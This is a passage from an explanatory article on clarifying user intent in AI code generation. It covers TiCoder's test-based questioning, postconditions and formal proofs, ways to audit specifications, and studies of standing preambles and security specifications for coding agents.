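*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, which uses tests to ask users what they meant. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. It then shows the user one test and asks whether the output is right. The user can answer yes, no or "undefined", which means that the program should never receive that input. TiCoder deletes the programs that conflict with the answer and repeats the process. It finally returns the remaining programs and the tests that the user approved.

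The best test to show is one that splits the candidates evenly, because either answer then removes about half of them. If G⁺ is the set of programs that pass test t and G⁻ the set that fail it, the test's score is

$$s(t) = \frac{\min(|G^+|, |G^-|)}{\max(|G^+|, |G^-|)}$$

Take the shopkeeper's ten programs again, seven of which keep one copy of each number. TiCoder has two tests to choose from:

```python
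remove_duplicates([3, 1, 2]) == [3, 1, 2]
remove_duplicates([1, 2, 2, 3]) == [1, 2, 3]
```

All ten programs pass the first test, so it scores 0. Seven pass the second and three fail, so it scores 3/7, or about 0.43, and TiCoder shows her that test. She answers no, because customer 2 ordered twice, and TiCoder discards the seven programs that pass it. Her answer rules out one of the two readings without her having to read any of the programs.

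If all ten candidates had kept one copy, the second test would also have scored 0, and TiCoder would have had no basis for ranking it higher. Clustering has the same limitation. But if TiCoder did show her the test, her "no" would eliminate every candidate, which is at least a clear warning.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried the method on 15 people. Lahiri calls them professional developers, but more than half were academics. Each person did three tasks, each with a different assistant. In each task, they had to find the only correct program among five written by AI. One assistant showed all five programs at once. Another began by asking yes-or-no questions about two tests and removed the programs that conflicted with the answers. The third showed only the test input and asked for the correct output.

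| Assistant | Correct answers (%) | Average time (seconds) | Reported mental load (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tests | 40 | 328 | 45 |
| Yes-or-no tests | 84 | 284 | 28 |
| User supplies the output | 64 | 254 | 30 |

Only the yes-or-no version of TiCoder was significantly more accurate than the version without tests. Both versions reduced the reported load, but the differences in time were not significant.

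People seem to be better at judging a program's output than at working it out themselves. In one task, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for `[1, 2, 4, 6]` was 0. Everyone who was shown that answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply their own wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might have approved a wrong answer just as readily. In another task, however, both suggested outputs were wrong, and every participant who saw them rejected them.

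The researchers also told the participants exactly what the program should do. The study therefore shows that tests help people recognise a correct program, but not that they help someone like the shopkeeper realise that her own request has two readings. That does seem likely, though, when a test includes a customer who ordered twice.

A larger simulation with four models on MBPP and HumanEval used the reference solution to supply the user's answers. Pass@1 rose by an average of 45.97 percentage points within five answers. Real users would probably gain less, since they make mistakes, and a single wrong answer deletes every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a test they are unsure about.

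### Stating the behaviour for every input

A test fixes the behaviour for one input. A postcondition is a statement that must hold for the output whatever the input is. For the shopkeeper, it could say that every customer in the result ordered exactly once, and that every customer who ordered exactly once is in the result. Lahiri gives a version for "remove duplicates", which looks like this with her names:

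```python
assert all(orders.count(c) == 1 for c in result)
assert all(c in result for c in orders if orders.count(c) == 1)
```

If either line is false when the program runs, the program stops with an error instead of returning a wrong list. This happens only when a bad input arrives, perhaps long after the program went into use. A proof covers every possible input in advance. Languages such as Dafny let a programmer write the postcondition in logic, and a program verifier tries to show that no allowed input can produce an output that violates it.

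Models can write useful postconditions. Lahiri describes research in which they caught one in eight of several hundred real bugs in large Java projects. In another project, 3DGen, AI agents translated the published descriptions of 20 network formats into a specialised language, from which a compiler generated parsers with proofs of correctness. Those descriptions were technical standards, though, which are far more precise than an ordinary request.

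A proof shows only that the program meets the specification, which may differ from what the user wanted. If the specification required one copy of each number, a verifier would accept the program that gives the shopkeeper the wrong list.

Even the postcondition above, which follows the right reading, has a gap. For the orders `[1, 2, 2, 3]`, it accepts `[1, 3]` but also `[1, 1, 3]`, which would send customer 1 two letters. A stricter version closes the gap:

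```python
assert result == [c for c in orders if orders.count(c) == 1]
```

But the right-hand side is already the whole program, so for a task this small, checking the specification is no easier than checking the code. Formal specifications are more useful when the result is easy to describe but hard to compute efficiently.

### Checking the specification itself

Lahiri describes two measures of a specification's quality that researchers can calculate from tests before any program exists. A specification is sound on a set of tests if it accepts every correct output. Its completeness is the share of altered, wrong outputs that it rejects.

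In one test of the shopkeeper's first postcondition, `[1, 2, 2, 3]` should become `[1, 3]`. The postcondition accepts that output, so it is sound on this test. Of four altered versions of the correct output, it rejects `[1, 2, 3]` and `[1]` but accepts `[3, 1]` and `[1, 1, 3]`, so its completeness is 50%. If the order of the letters doesn't matter to her, `[3, 1]` isn't a mistake and the score is too low, so someone has to decide which alterations count as wrong.

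These automated measures have caught errors that experts missed. Expert reviewers had rated as "strong" a Dafny specification for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and none to appear in the result twice, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The correct version says that an element is in the result if and only if it is in both lists. Across the evaluation, the measures exposed three specifications with the wrong rating and two that contradicted themselves because of copying errors.

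Another check is to translate the same sentence into logic several times and see whether the translations mean the same thing. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) made five translations of each of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine and compared them using a solver. It flagged 12 requirements as ambiguous. For example, one rule covered flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another "200 to 400 mL/min", so it was unclear which applied at exactly 200. After a rewrite guided by the solver's findings, all the translations agreed.

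That agreement has the same weakness as a SpecFix rewrite. It shows that the sentence now has one meaning, but only someone who knows how the machine should behave can confirm that the meaning is right.

### Rules given before generation

The remedies described so far deal with one request at a time. A standing preamble instead states requirements that apply to many requests and that people seldom type. *Specification Before Generation* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a 267-word preamble on 50 programming tasks from finance, healthcare and insurance. Dhuri pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before generating any programs.

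The preamble includes rules such as these:

- Calculate money in exact decimals or whole cents, because the usual format for fractions can't store an amount like 0.10 exactly.
- Attach a time zone to every time.
- Require a unique key with each payment request, so that a repeated request doesn't charge the customer twice.
- Store passwords only in a scrambled form that is slow to crack.

Five models did each task once with the preamble and once without. Nine automatic checkers then looked for particular defects. The table shows the total defects across all five models.

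| Area | Tasks | Defects without preamble | Defects with preamble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | 12 | 66 | 8 |
| Repeated requests | 12 | 32 | 2 |
| Dates and times | 12 | 31 | 5 |
| Access and passwords | 14 | 19 | 8 |
| All | 50 | 148 | 23 |

The reduction was statistically significant for every model. It was largest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which went from 44 defects to 9, and smallest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which went from 12 to 4.

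In 150 of the 250 comparisons, the programs written with and without the preamble had the same number of defects, and in 5 the preamble version had more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had one access defect either way, and Gemini's access defects fell only from 5 to 4. Two of the date tasks produced no defects in either version. Both tasks already mentioned time zones, which suggests that a rule adds little when the request covers the point.

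Dhuri wrote the preamble, the tasks and the checkers, and the checkers looked for exactly the defects that the preamble forbids. Bandit, an independent security scanner, supports the result, since its count of the more serious problems fell from 53 to 11. But the study didn't test whether the programs worked, and a refund function, for example, can use exact decimals and still refund the wrong amount.

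The study also had no neutral preamble of the same length for comparison, so some of the gain may come from the model reasoning longer before it wrote code. Dhuri cites a study by Garg in which asking a model to reason first, without any specification, reproduced much of the apparent benefit on easy tasks. Extra reasoning could hardly explain the whole effect here, because it is unlikely on its own to make a model ask for a payment key.

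Dhuri describes two less encouraging studies of the instruction files that teams keep for coding agents. Neither found a general improvement, and in one the files raised costs by more than 20%. Dhuri argues that such files mostly describe how a team works, whereas the preamble states what must be true of the program. This distinction would also fit the mixed results of general security reminders, but no study has yet compared the two kinds of text on the same tasks.

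A general preamble can't resolve an ambiguity specific to one request. Dhuri's preamble tells the model to interpret unclear requirements in the strictest way that fits the task, but it is hard to say which reading of "remove duplicates" is stricter.

### Specifications for a whole application

In specification-driven development, a team writes a structured description of an application, and an agent builds the application from it. These descriptions usually cover what users can do and leave security implicit. *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues, June 2026) measured how much an agent gains when the description also covers security.

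An agent running GPT-5.3-Codex built the server for a tennis-court booking service from the same functional description under three conditions. The first added nothing about security. The second added a general industry standard, the OWASP Application Security Verification Standard. The third instead added a security model written for this application, with rules about who may do what to which booking. The agent built the server three times in each condition, and the table shows the most common result on 221 hidden tests.

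| Hidden tests | Number | Failed, no security text | Failed, general standard | Failed, application's own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business rules | 43 | 17 | 15 | 9 |
| Input validation | 38 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Authorization | 30 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Format of requests and replies | 34 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| All categories | 221 | 50 | 42 | 36 |

The application's own rules helped most with requirements that a general standard can't cover, such as allowing managers to change only the courts they manage. The general standard worked just as well for input validation, and the format of replies got slightly worse with the application's own rules.

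The results barely varied between runs, but they come from one application and one model. Grynets and colleagues supplied both the security model and the tests, so the two may match more closely than they would in practice. The best version still failed 36 tests.

Writing such rules takes work, and a model can do only part of it. In a separate experiment, a model received a description of another system and had to identify its security threats. It fully covered 5 of the 11 threats on an existing list and partly covered the other 6.

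### What each remedy costs and misses

| Remedy | What the user has to do | Errors it catches | Errors it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic rewriting | Nothing, or supply an example | Programs that contradict the example or each other | A common but wrong reading, if there is no example |
| Approved tests | Answer a few yes-or-no questions | Readings that differ on the inputs shown | Readings that no candidate follows, and untested inputs |
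| Postcondition with a proof | Understand and confirm a formal statement | Any departure from the statement, on any input | A statement that is wrong or too weak |
| Standing rules | Write or adopt them once | Requirements that people often forget to mention | Choices specific to one request, and rules the model doesn't follow |

All of these remedies except standing rules work better once the user has confirmed an example. If the shopkeeper approves a test in which `[1, 2, 2, 3]` becomes `[1, 3]`, SpecFix can use it to choose the right wording, TiCoder can use it to discard programs, and a programmer can use it to check a postcondition. The test can also stay in a file next to the code, so an agent can run it after a summary has dropped her explanation, or in a new session that never included it.

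For a mailing list, one or two such tests are probably enough. A proof is worth the extra effort for code that handles untrusted input, such as a network parser.
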